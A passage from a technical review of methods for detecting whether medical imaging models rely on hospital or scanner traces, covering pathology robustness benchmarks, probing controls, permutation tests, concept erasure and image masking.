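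Scores also vary widely within PathoROB, whose index is an average over three datasets. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 in the 2025 version of the study. Phikon-v2 averages 0.47, but it scores 0.77 on esophageal tissue and only 0.02 on Camelyon, a set of lymph-node tiles with and without breast cancer. On Camelyon, nearly all of a tile's informative neighbors for Phikon-v2 come from the same hospital but have a different diagnosis.

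### From neighbors to wrong predictions

The published version, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), also tests the consequences for predictions on tiles and whole slides, for retrieving similar cases and for clustering. In one test, as Grisi and colleagues describe it, the researchers plant a shortcut by training linear probes to recognize the biological class while increasing the correlation between class and center from a Cramér's V of 0 to 1. They keep the total number of training images constant for each class and for each center. They then test the probes on balanced images from the same centers and on images from other centers.

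BIFOLD describes a model that confidently labeled a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital that the model had learned to associate with healthy tissue.

PathoROB summarizes the damage from a shortcut as the average relative drop in accuracy. Grisi and colleagues object that this measure can treat very different failures as equal. With two classes, a fall from 60% to 50% and a fall from 95% to 79% both count as a 17% drop, but the first removes all of the probe's accuracy above chance and the second removes only about 35% of it. Their alternative divides the loss in accuracy by the probe's accuracy above chance before the shortcut was planted.

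Larger encoders trained on more varied data tended to be more robust, as did those trained on images with text. PANDA-PLUS-Bench reports a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the amount of training data. Kömen and colleagues also tried correcting the images' stain colors and adjusting the embeddings to remove differences between centers. This reduced the errors but did not eliminate them, even when they combined the two methods.

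### What the average hides

The revised index adds up the counts from all tiles, so a high value can hide a group of tiles for which the hospital still dominates. Grisi and colleagues also found that many tiles don't contribute to the index. On Camelyon, PathoROB's procedure uses only the 11 nearest neighbors, and for most tiles, each of the 11 matches the tile on both diagnosis and hospital or on neither. Depending on the encoder, between 10% and 46% of the tiles affected the score. Phikon-v2's score of 0.02 came from 17% of the tiles. Scores for two encoders can therefore be based on different tiles.

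Their replacement gives every tile its own score. For each tile they find the five nearest neighbors with the same diagnosis from another hospital and the five nearest with another diagnosis from the same hospital, however far away these are. If the average distances are d_SO and d_OS, the tile's margin is

(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

A positive margin means diagnosis outweighs hospital for that tile. At a margin of 0.20, for example, the neighbors that share only the hospital are 1.5 times as far away as those that share only the diagnosis.

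Virchow2 and another encoder, CONCH, both had a median margin of 0.20 on Camelyon, the highest of the 20 encoders tested. But the margin was zero or negative for 12.9% of tiles with Virchow2 and 22.5% with CONCH. In the worst tenth of tiles, the average margin was −0.11 for Virchow2 and −0.20 for CONCH. All 20 encoders had a negative average in the worst tenth on all three datasets.

The new measure adds little for ranking whole encoders. Its ranking on Camelyon correlated at 0.95 with the revised index's ranking, and a simple nearest-neighbor probe for the hospital gave almost the reverse ranking (−0.94). The measure is useful for finding the vulnerable tiles, which developers could then check for a common tissue type or hospital. Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown that this helps diagnose problems in a single model.

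### Fine-tuning for a higher index

Several groups have tried to improve existing encoders by briefly training them further. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) raised the average index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87. The table shows five of these encoders.

| Encoder | Camelyon, before | Camelyon, after | Average of three datasets, before | Average of three datasets, after |
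|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.011 | 0.244 | 0.476 | 0.630 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 0.702 | 0.469 | 0.806 |
| UNI2-h | 0.544 | 0.901 | 0.757 | 0.908 |
| Virchow2 | 0.799 | 0.935 | 0.858 | 0.918 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.862 | 0.926 | 0.886 | 0.918 |

Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's embeddings of lymph-node tiles clustered by hospital and not at all by the presence of cancer. Fine-tuning reversed this, even though none of the five hospitals had supplied images for it. All ten encoders also improved on average across 63 slide-level tasks, from 54.9 to 56.6 points. Filiot and colleagues did not publish their method, so other groups can't easily check what produced the gains.

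*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a similar approach, SPECTRA. Its training images show 46 types of human tissue, prepared with 13 staining protocols and scanned on seven scanners. The encoder receives a tile with one combination of stain and scanner and must match it to the tile showing the same spot in the tissue, out of 900 candidates that all share a different combination. Recognizing the stain or scanner doesn't help, because all the candidates share both.

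SPECTRA raised the index of all seven encoders tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. By the paper's own account, these gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the index to choose which version of each encoder to keep. In independent tests, the AUC averaged over 38 slide classification tasks also rose for every encoder, by 0.009 to 0.038.

Performance fell on one set of TCGA images in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5 points on average. Many TCGA centers supplied only certain cancers, so an encoder that loses a shortcut should do worse there. Losing useful biological information would also lower performance, and the experiments can't distinguish between these two causes.

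Other developers have trained new encoders with robustness in mind. Li, Amidi and colleagues (*HERO*, 2026) trained HERO on about 575,000 slides. It has an index of 0.892, compared with 0.861 for Virchow2, which was trained on more than five times as many slides, so a larger training set is not the only way to achieve a high score. *Atlas 2* (2026) reports that its models were the most robust of those it compared. Aignostics, the company that developed them, also helped to create PathoROB.

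### What neighbors reveal about a diagnosis

A model with a low index can still diagnose correctly. In Grisi and colleagues' tests on Camelyon, a nearest-neighbor classifier using Phikon-v2 told tumor from normal tissue with 95.4% accuracy, despite the index of 0.02. The dataset contains equal numbers of tumor and normal tiles from each hospital, so the classifier could find the right answer among tiles from the same hospital. It would have no such tiles to compare with the first slides from a new hospital.

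A linear classifier can also ignore differences that dominate the distances between embeddings. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is 1 for a tumor and 0 for normal tissue, and the second is c for one hospital and 0 for the other. A tumor tile is then at distance 1 from a normal tile from the same hospital and at distance c from a tumor tile from the other hospital. If c is 3, hospital affects distance more than diagnosis does, and if c is 1/3, the reverse is true. A final layer that puts all its weight on the first number gives the same predictions in both cases. The ultrasound network that carried scanner information without apparently using it may have been a real example.

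Even so, the strength of a trace affects what a classifier is likely to learn. Grisi and colleagues ran PathoROB's planted-shortcut test on the same 20 encoders and found that those with higher median margins lost less accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 for images from the training hospitals and 0.64 to 0.85 for those from elsewhere. The revised index predicted the losses at the training hospitals about as well. One likely reason trace strength matters is that training penalizes large weights, and a classifier needs only a small weight to use a feature that varies a lot. Neighborhood measures can thus help a developer choose an encoder when hospital and diagnosis may be correlated, but they don't show whether a particular classifier learned the shortcut.

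Measures of hospital traces are less reliable as a guide to accuracy in ordinary use. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) compared eight encoders on 621 skin tumor slides from two Spanish hospitals. Encoders that grouped slides more strongly by hospital tended to classify tumors less accurately, and this grouping explained 35% to 43% of the variation in accuracy. With only eight encoders, a relationship of that size could be due to chance. PLIP, the encoder with the strongest grouping, was trained on pictures from Twitter, which may have made it less accurate for reasons unrelated to this grouping.

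Comparing hospitals also doesn't separate the effects of stain, scanner and patients. A more direct test changes the staining or scanning under controlled conditions and compares the diagnoses. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* (2026) did this for seven models on soft tissue tumors and found encouraging robustness, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. Such tests need to examine the predicted probabilities as well as the AUC. The SPECTRA paper cites a study that scanned the same slides on different devices and found that the AUC stayed largely stable while the probabilities shifted. A change of scanner could therefore move a patient across a treatment threshold, even if the model still ranked all the patients in the same order.

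## Testing whether a trained model uses what it encodes

Probes identified the hospital almost perfectly in several medical models, but a high probe score doesn't show whether the diagnoses depend on the hospital. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this with language models in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. Their probes could detect a property even when the models didn't need it for their task.

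One study trained models to decide whether the second of two sentences followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. The control models were trained only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help them choose the right answer. Comparison models were trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. The researchers then gave both kinds of model sentences in both tenses and probed the sentence embeddings for the tense of the main verb. In one model design, the probe identified the tense with 82.8% accuracy in the control model and 82.9% in the comparison model, where guessing would give 50%. They repeated this for two other grammatical properties and three other designs, and the two scores never differed by more than 3 percentage points.

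Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings the models started with. When the researchers trained the embeddings from scratch, the probe's accuracy for tense fell to 61–64%, but it was again about the same with and without the control. In another experiment, on artificial strings of letters, they inserted an extra letter into half the strings at random. The letter had nothing to do with the task, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller embeddings carried less of this irrelevant information.

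The same control would work for images. Researchers could train a pneumonia classifier on X-rays from a single scanner, so that it can't learn the scanner as a shortcut, then probe it for scanner identity using images from several scanners. If the probe scores as high on this classifier as on the suspect one, the score is not evidence of a shortcut in either. Ravichander and colleagues add that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one, since a model can't use information that its embedding lacks.

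Some tests of whether a model uses the metadata it encodes retrain the encoder, for example with a penalty for encoding the metadata. The tests below leave the encoder unchanged and work with its predictions, final-layer weights or embeddings.

### Comparing cases with the same label

It's tempting to check simply whether a model's predictions are associated with the scanner or hospital. But a perfect model can fail that check. In the example of the two hospitals, a perfect classifier would call 80% of the first hospital's patients sick and 20% of the second's, because those are the true rates. *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (2021) therefore argues for a condition that takes the true label into account:

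P(ŷ | y, c) = P(ŷ | y),

where ŷ is the prediction, y the true label and c the confound. Among patients with the same diagnosis, in other words, the hospital should make no difference to the prediction. The perfect classifier meets this condition. The rule that calls everyone at the first hospital sick does not, since it mislabels all the healthy patients there and none at the second.

Suppose researchers test a pneumonia classifier on 200 healthy patients from each of two scanners, with one image per patient.

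| | Called sick | Called healthy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Scanner B | 60 | 140 | 30% |

To test whether luck could explain the gap, the researchers shuffle the scanner labels among the 400 healthy patients many times. Each shuffle has the same 80 false positives, so each scanner gets 40 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. The real counts are five standard deviations from 40, and only about one shuffle in a million would produce such a large gap. They do the same among the sick patients. Shuffling within each group preserves the link between scanner and illness, so this link alone can't produce a positive result.

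This procedure doesn't work when the label is a continuous number, such as a test score, because few people share exactly the same value. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, solves the problem with the partial confounder test. It first estimates q(c | y), the probability of each value of the confound for a given label. It then picks pairs of cases, i and j, and decides at random whether to swap their confound values. The odds of a swap depend on how well each value would fit the other case's label:

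odds = [q(c_i | y_j) / q(c_i | y_i)] × [q(c_j | y_i) / q(c_j | y_j)].

In the two-hospital example, the odds of swapping the hospitals of two sick patients are even. For a sick patient at the first hospital and a healthy one at the second, the odds are (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.2 / 0.8), or 1 to 16, because the swap would put each patient at the less likely hospital for their label. After many swaps, the shuffled confound is still associated with the label but has no other connection to the predictions. The test measures how much of the variation in the predictions the confound explains (R²), and the p-value is the share of shuffled copies that explain at least as much as the real confound.

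The calculation uses only the labels, predictions and confound values, so it works for any model. In Spisak's simulations with 1,000 cases, the test detected a confound at least 94% of the time when the confound explained about 4% of the variation in predictions. With 100 cases, the confound had to explain about 12% for the test to detect it 75% to 98% of the time.

No test of this kind can be reliable for every data distribution, so the result depends on a reasonable estimate of q(c | y). If the label has only two values, shuffling within each label group avoids the need for this estimate.

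Spisak applied the test to a model that predicted autism from brain scans of 866 people at many imaging centers. The model's inputs were measures of how activity in different brain regions varies together, not the images themselves. The center explained 1.9% of the variation in diagnosis but 16.9% of the variation in the predictions (p < 0.0001). ComBat, a widely used correction for differences between centers, reduced the bias but did not eliminate it (p = 0.009). A simpler correction left no detectable bias. Either correction raised the model's AUC from 0.71 to 0.75, so the center differences had been hurting its accuracy.

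A companion test, the full test, checks whether the confound completely explains the predictions. Its null hypothesis is that, within each center, the predictions are unrelated to the true label. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* uses both tests. A low p-value is evidence of bias in the partial test, but in the full test it is evidence that the model has learned something besides the confound.

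### Other causes of the gap

The gap between 10% and 30% shows that the classifier's errors depend on something that differs between the scanners, though the cause may not be a learned shortcut.

If the classifier produces more false positives on scanner B, the scanner may simply produce poorer images, in which case the classifier should also miss more of the sick patients scanned on B. A learned association between scanner B and pneumonia would instead cause more false positives but fewer misses. If the classifier missed 20% of sick patients on scanner A, missing 40% on B would suggest poor images, and missing 5% would suggest a shortcut. Even a result of 5% could have another explanation, because noise from scanner B might happen to resemble cloudy lungs. The scanner would then affect the answer, but not because of a correlation in the training data.

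The two scanners' patients may also differ. Suppose some people without pneumonia have scars from earlier lung disease, and the classifier wrongly flags 45% of them but only 5% of the rest, whichever scanner is used. If 25 of the 200 patients without pneumonia on scanner A have scars, and 125 of the 200 on scanner B do, the false-positive rates are 10% and 30%. The gap would disappear if patients were compared with others who had the same degree of scarring. Badgeley and colleagues' matched test sets for hip fractures control for such differences, but researchers can match patients only on recorded variables.

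Finally, labels may mean different things at different hospitals. In the study by Zech and colleagues, Mount Sinai's labels counted possible cases of pneumonia as positive. If another hospital's labels don't, the two hospitals will have different "healthy" patients, and their false-positive rates will differ even if the classifier treats every image alike.

### Comparing weight vectors

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* examines the final layer's weights instead of the predictions. The diagnostic classifier and a linear probe for the scanner each assign a weight to every number in the same embedding. If the two sets of weights are similar, the classifier and the probe rely on the same features.

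The method first finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most, known as principal components. It keeps enough of them to cover 99% of the variation, and never fewer than 50. It then projects both weight vectors onto these directions and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

w′ = w·Pᵀ,

cos(w′_task, w′_meta) = (w′_task · w′_meta) / (‖w′_task‖ × ‖w′_meta‖),

where the rows of P are the chosen directions. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The projection removes directions in which the embeddings barely vary, since weights there have little influence on the answer.

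Whether a cosine is large enough to be meaningful depends on the number of dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in k dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√k, which is 0.14 for 50 dimensions and 0.02 for the full 2,048 dimensions of the network in the study. A cosine of 0.1 would therefore be unremarkable in 50 dimensions but striking in 2,048. Trained weights aren't random directions, so probes trained on shuffled scanner labels would give a better null distribution for a particular model.

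To validate the method, the researchers planted a shortcut in the network that distinguishes four standard views of a fetus. They discarded training images until the scanner was a good predictor of the view. For example, 700 of the 1,000 remaining head images came from one scanner, and 658 of the 958 remaining abdomen images came from another. Cramér's V between scanner and view is about 0.53, close to the 0.6 of the two-hospital example.

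The accuracy scores barely changed. The network identified the view with 98.3% accuracy, compared with 99.0% for a network trained on balanced data, and the scanner probe scored 80.0%, compared with 77.0%. But the weights for the views and the scanners became noticeably more aligned. Their alignment increased even more in a network trained to predict the view and the metadata together.

The paper cautions that strong alignment could mean either that the network uses the scanner to recognize the view or that the probe uses the view to recognize the scanner. The second is a serious possibility here because the researchers also trained the scanner probe on the biased images. If 70% of head images come from one scanner, a skull is good evidence of that scanner. A probe that relies on skulls will align with the view classifier even if that classifier ignores the scanner completely. Training the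 probe on balanced images would have removed this ambiguity.

The researchers then examined SA-SonoNet, an existing model that predicts preterm birth from ultrasound images of the cervix. A probe could identify the scanner from the model's embeddings with an AUC of 77%, but the weights for scanner were only weakly aligned with those for preterm birth. The weights for cervical length, the standard clinical measure of risk, were moderately aligned. So were those for pixel spacing, the physical size each pixel represents, which the model receives as an input. The conclusion that the model is decoupled from acquisition factors is therefore too broad, especially if pixel spacing differs between scanners.

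The probe for birth weight barely worked (its AUC was 61%), so its weights don't identify a feature that the model could be using. Birth weight was strongly aligned with the prediction, which makes clinical sense because premature babies weigh less, but the revised paper calls this alignment "functionally meaningless". The published abstract gives cervical length as its example of a clinically relevant factor, replacing the birth weight example in an earlier abstract.

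### A shortcut with zero alignment

Low alignment doesn't rule out shortcut learning as the cause when a model does badly on a new scanner, though the paper also argues that it does. A small example shows why the paper's inference fails.

Take an embedding of two numbers. The second, z₂, is −1 for scanner A and 1 for scanner B, and each scanner supplies half the images. The first is meant to measure how cloudy the lungs are, but it also picks up noise from the scanner:

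z₁ = 0.8·z₂ + 0.6·e,

where e is the true cloudiness, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and is unrelated to the scanner. The disease classifier uses only z₁, so its weights are (1, 0). The best scanner probe uses only z₂, which identifies the scanner perfectly, so its weights are (0, 1). The cosine between them is zero. Yet their outputs have a correlation of 0.8, and moving a patient from scanner A to scanner B raises the disease score by 1.6 standard deviations.

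Projecting the weights onto principal components doesn't help. The two components account for 90% and 10% of the variation, so the method keeps both, and the projection only rotates the vectors without changing the angle between them. The correlation between the outputs is

(w_aᵀ Σ w_b) / √( (w_aᵀ Σ w_a) × (w_bᵀ Σ w_b) ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. It is guaranteed to equal the cosine only if the embeddings vary equally in every direction. Real embeddings don't, so low alignment alone can't rule out a shortcut.

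Correlating the outputs would detect this case, but it can also give a false positive. If a larger share of scanner B's patients are sick, the outputs will correlate even when z₁ contains no scanner noise. Comparing the outputs only among patients with the same diagnosis, as in the conditional test, avoids this problem.

### Erasing the trace from the embedding

Researchers can also remove the scanner information from the embedding and see whether the answers change. One way to do so is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023) and tested by removing information about gender from a language model. With two scanners, it replaces each embedding z with

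r(z) = z − g · [gᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)] / [gᵀ Σ⁻¹ g],

where g is the difference between the average embeddings of the two scanners and μ is the average of all embeddings. The fraction estimates how much of the scanner difference is present in a particular image, and the formula subtracts that much of it.

In the two-number example, g is (1.6, 2), and the erased embedding is (0.6·e, 0). Erasure changes the disease score from 0.8·z₂ + 0.6·e to 0.6·e, which no longer depends on the scanner. It therefore reveals the shortcut that comparing the weights did not reveal.

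After erasure, images from the two scanners have the same average embedding. This guarantees that no linear probe can predict the scanner with a lower cross-entropy, or any other convex loss, than a constant guess. LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the embeddings of any linear edit that achieves this. The guarantee holds only for the data used to compute the edit, so researchers should run a new probe on other images to check the erasure.

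To test whether an existing classifier uses information encoded in its embeddings, researchers erase that information, keep the final layer frozen, and compare the classifier's predictions before and after. Removing any direction from an embedding can change some predictions, so they also need a control that removes a random direction. Retraining the final layer instead tests whether the task can be done without the erased information, not whether the original classifier used it.

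Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, took the retraining approach with six encoders and 230,697 chest X-rays. They used linear regression to subtract one patient characteristic at a time from the embeddings, then trained new linear classifiers for ten findings, such as pneumonia. The table gives averages over the encoders, and the drop is also averaged over the findings.

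| Characteristic | AUC of the probe | Drop in AUC for the findings after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest to recover of the 24 patient characteristics tested, but erasing it made almost no difference. Erasing heart failure, which was harder to recover, made the most difference. The same procedure would work for scanner characteristics.

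Erasing a characteristic can lower a model's performance even when the characteristic isn't a shortcut. Heart failure, for example, can cause fluid in and around the lungs, so its signs on an X-ray are partly signs of those findings. The strength of the association between characteristic and finding explained about half of the variation in the performance drops. Some of that relationship could come from the model actually using the characteristic, but some could come from damage done by the erasure.

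### Collateral damage

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, explain how this damage arises. They studied erasure as a way to protect patients' privacy, but their results also matter for tests of use. Their main example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. The tube is a well-known shortcut for classifiers because it appears only after someone has diagnosed and treated the patient. In their 19,237 X-rays, 88% of images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without.

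Erasing the tube with LEACE can change the scores of a classifier that never used it. Suppose a linear classifier ignores the tube and scores images with a pneumothorax higher by d on average. Images with a tube will still score higher on average, by (0.88 − 0.11) × d = 0.77d, because 88% of them show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others. LEACE has to make the two averages equal. If the score still separates images with and without a pneumothorax by d in both groups, the score of every image with a tube must fall by 0.77d relative to the others. An image with both a tube and a pneumothorax then scores only 0.23d higher on average than an image with neither.

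When He and colleagues erased the tube from the embeddings of RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays, the AUC of a retrained linear classifier for pneumothorax fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Even among images with no tube, it fell from 0.886 to 0.808. The tube can't help rank images that don't contain one, so at least this second drop came from damage to other features.

The proposed remedy is to erase only the differences between tube and no-tube images that share a diagnosis. With this version, the AUC fell to 0.865. This version is a better starting point for testing whether the model uses the tube information, because it preserves the difference between tube and no-tube images that the diagnosis explains.

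The original classifier probably used the tube to some extent. Its pneumothorax score separated images with a tube from those without one at an AUC of 0.909, above the maximum of 0.886 possible for a score that reflected only the true diagnosis.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

A small neural network trained on the same erased embeddings detected pneumothorax almost as well as before (AUC 0.897, compared with 0.918). LEACE equalizes the groups' average embeddings, but a nonlinear classifier can use other differences between the groups. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) found the same for patients' sex in RAD-DINO. Erasing sex, race and age together reduced the AUC of a linear probe for sex from 0.998 to 0.683, but a small neural network still reached 0.994.

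If a model passes its embedding through further nonlinear layers, unchanged answers after erasure are weak evidence that it did not use the trace. The test is more reliable when only a linear layer follows the embedding, but it can still mislead. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) warns that information about an erased concept can leak through a linear classifier's predictions.

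A change in the answers can be informative even when the erasure is incomplete. Askari and Golnari trained small neural networks on embeddings from another encoder, BiomedCLIP, and measured how often the networks called sick patients healthy. Before erasure, this rate was 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group. Afterward, it was 5.4 points higher, and the networks' average AUC had fallen by about 0.02. With RAD-DINO, the gap narrowed less, from 13.6 to 10.1 points. The narrower gaps suggest that the erased information contributed to missed diagnoses in younger patients, but they don't show which characteristic was responsible, because three were erased at once.

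## Tests that alter or mask the image

Erasing a trace from an embedding can also damage unrelated features. Researchers can instead change only the suspected cue in the image, run the unchanged model on both versions and compare the outputs. Both versions show the same patient, so any difference must come from the edit. The compression tests on detectors of generated images used this method, as did the tests of encoders with recompressed and paired photographs.

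Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a "spurious score" for such tests. They take images that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to class j, add the cue, and compute the share that the model now assigns to j:

score = P( model(x with cue) = j | model(x) ≠ j ).

If pasting a hospital tag onto 100 X-rays that a model called healthy makes it call 90 of them sick, the score is 0.9.

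The kind of edit depends on whether the cue is confined to one part of the image. Researchers can cover a chest drain, a ruler beside a mole or a letter in the corner, paint it out, or paste it into other pictures. Scanner texture and compression extend over the whole picture, so covering one part leaves the cue in the rest. Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024), in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*, describe a network trained only on blank, 20-pixel-wide corners of face photographs. It identified the person 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.57% for guessing.

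Testing for a cue that has no specific location requires editing the whole image, such as by changing its noise, contrast or compression. Erukude and colleagues propose filters and mathematical transforms that affect the visible content differently from the background traces. The cue can also be a frequency pattern, meaning a pattern of fine or coarse detail. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, found that ImageNet models of two different designs rely on such patterns.

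### Hiding the lungs

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) hid the part of the image that a doctor would examine. They used 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection, labeled for five conditions. They trained one set of networks on full images and the others on images showing either only the lungs or everything except the lungs. The mask followed either the exact outline of the lungs or a rectangle around them. The rectangle is the stricter test, because an exact outline reveals the shape of what it hides.

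Networks trained and tested without the contents of the rectangle still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. Simple classifiers given only the patient's sex, birth year and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.72 and 0.60. The rest of the image therefore contains strong cues, but these networks had nothing else to learn from, so the result does not show whether a network trained on whole images would use them.

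The networks trained on full images could learn from the lungs or from the rest of the image, and for all five conditions they did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs. When the mask followed the lungs' exact outline, their lungs-only scores for three conditions were near or below chance.

Some of the evidence outside the lungs is legitimate. An enlarged heart remains visible when an exact mask hides the lungs, and fluid collects at their edges. But a radiology resident who examined a sample of the images with the lungs hidden identified only 2 of the 35 conditions that were present, so legitimate evidence probably doesn't explain most of the networks' success.

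The low lungs-only scores are less informative because the networks had never seen masked images in training, and unfamiliarity can explain a low score. Lungs-only images were the least familiar kind, with an average cosine similarity of 0.76 between their embeddings and those of the full images, compared with 0.90 for images without lungs. Unfamiliarity can't easily explain why a network ranks sick patients above healthy ones when the lungs are missing.

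When Sourget and colleagues enlarged the mask over the lungs, the AUC for most conditions did not fall sharply until the mask covered most of the image, so the cues must be spread widely across it. A separate analysis of which regions mattered highlighted pacemakers in some patients with enlarged hearts, but also image edges with no apparent medical meaning.

### A shortcut inside the right region

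The same study trained networks to detect glaucoma in 1,345 retinal photographs taken with three cameras. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Each network in the table was tested on the same kind of image it was trained on.

| Visible part of the photograph | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Optic disc only | 0.78 |
| Rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
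| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

One would expect these scores from networks without a shortcut, because the disc alone gives the best result and hiding it leaves performance near chance. But the AUC shows only that the useful information is in the disc, not which of its properties the network uses. The relevant sign of glaucoma is the size of the pale cup at the disc's center relative to the whole disc, and the size of the disc alone does not indicate the disease.

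To test for reliance on size, the researchers enlarged the masks of one group of patients at a time. With the disc-only network, even the smallest enlargement raised the AUC to 1.0. This shows that the mask strongly affected the network's output, but it does not isolate the effect of disc size, because an enlarged mask also reveals a ring of tissue around the disc that was absent from the training images. The result also does not show that a network trained on full photographs uses disc size. Resizing the disc itself within an otherwise unchanged photograph would be a better test.

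### Chest drains

The previous section described how He and colleagues erased chest drains from embeddings. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) used a simpler test to study these tubes. They trained networks on up to 24,000 X-rays from the CheXpert collection to detect pneumothorax, then built three test sets, each with 300 images showing a pneumothorax and 300 showing neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. The table gives the AUC for the largest training set, on CheXpert and on a second collection, NIH-CXR14.

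| Pneumothorax images in the test set | CheXpert | NIH-CXR14 |
|---|---|---|
| All with a drain | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Half with a drain | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| None with a drain | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The middle score is roughly the average of the other two, so the overall AUC depends on how many treated patients the test set includes. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues set out to replicate an earlier study that found a larger gap, with an AUC of 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without. The score without drains matters more to a hospital that wants to find untreated cases, since doctors already know about patients who have a drain.

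This test compares different patients instead of editing their images. Patients with drains may have more visible disease or more equipment around them, which could also make their images easier to classify. Removing only the drain from an X-ray would separate its effect from the effects of these other differences.

### When the mask becomes a cue

Blacking out part of an image removes information but also adds a black shape with sharp edges. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem, known as missingness bias, in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*. In their examples, a conventional network classified a partly masked panda as a soccer ball and a partly masked corgi as a doormat.

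Cropping avoids the edges that masking creates inside an image, but it can't remove an object in the middle. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained separate networks on full chest X-rays, on X-rays cropped to the lungs, and on X-rays with everything away from the lungs masked. On images from another collection, the average diagnostic AUC was 0.742 for the full X-rays, 0.738 for the cropped ones and 0.696 for the masked ones. Masking lowered the AUC more than cropping did, even though it left a margin around the lungs.

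Vision transformers divide an image into small squares, called tokens, and can process it with some squares missing. Kang and colleagues remove one of the 196 squares at a time and record how much the model's confidence in the correct class falls. They then divide the largest drop outside the object's bounding box by the largest drop inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential square is outside the box. In ImageNet, some high ratios came from watermarks.

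The ratio is less reliable than these examples make it look. For a model trained on labels, Kang and colleagues report an average ratio of 0.88 when the object covers at most 40 squares and 0.51 when it covers more than 120. Small objects leave more squares outside the box, so the largest drop is more likely to fall there by chance. A version that compares average drops instead of the largest ones gives the opposite pattern, 0.37 for small objects and 0.64 for large ones. The researchers also did not validate the scores against known shortcuts. Removing one square can't test for scanner texture, because the texture remains in the other 195.

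### Changing the acquisition settings

Software can imitate some differences in how an image was captured. Adding noise simulates a lower X-ray dose, cropping narrows the field of view, and adjusting the contrast window changes the range of intensities shown between black and white. But software can't easily turn an X-ray taken from the front into one taken from the back. This is a serious limit. Sutariya and Petersen cite a 2024 study by Lotter as evidence that the view is a major reason networks can recognize a patient's race.

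*The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence* tested 14 chest X-ray models on original images and on versions simulating two lower doses. The AUC changed by less than 0.005 on average and never by more than 0.014. Patient positioning had a larger effect than dose.

This is good evidence that lowering the dose does little harm to how patients are ranked, but weak evidence against a shortcut. Every image in a test set received the same change, as in the all-different setup for encoders, so a shift that affects all scores equally would not change the AUC.

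Suppose the scores of sick and healthy patients each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and sick patients score d points higher on average. The AUC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The results below assume that d is 1 and that a low dose adds 0.5 to any patient's score.

| Images at the low dose | Difference in average score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
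| None | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| All | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Sick patients only | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| Healthy patients only | 0.5 | 0.64 |

The simulated images from a dose study would be enough to run the last two tests. Reporting the average change in score for each diagnosis would also reveal the shift. Editing the whole image can also remove real evidence, as the two-step resizing of web photographs did, so a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show that the model used a shortcut.

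### Generated counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows how a picture would look if one thing in it were different, for example the same chest without the drain. Researchers can make these images with diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. Sourget and colleagues describe two such studies from 2024 and 2025. Weng and others restrict the edit to an automatically generated mask. Pérez-García and others specify which area should change, which should stay the same, and what the result should show, using a text prompt.

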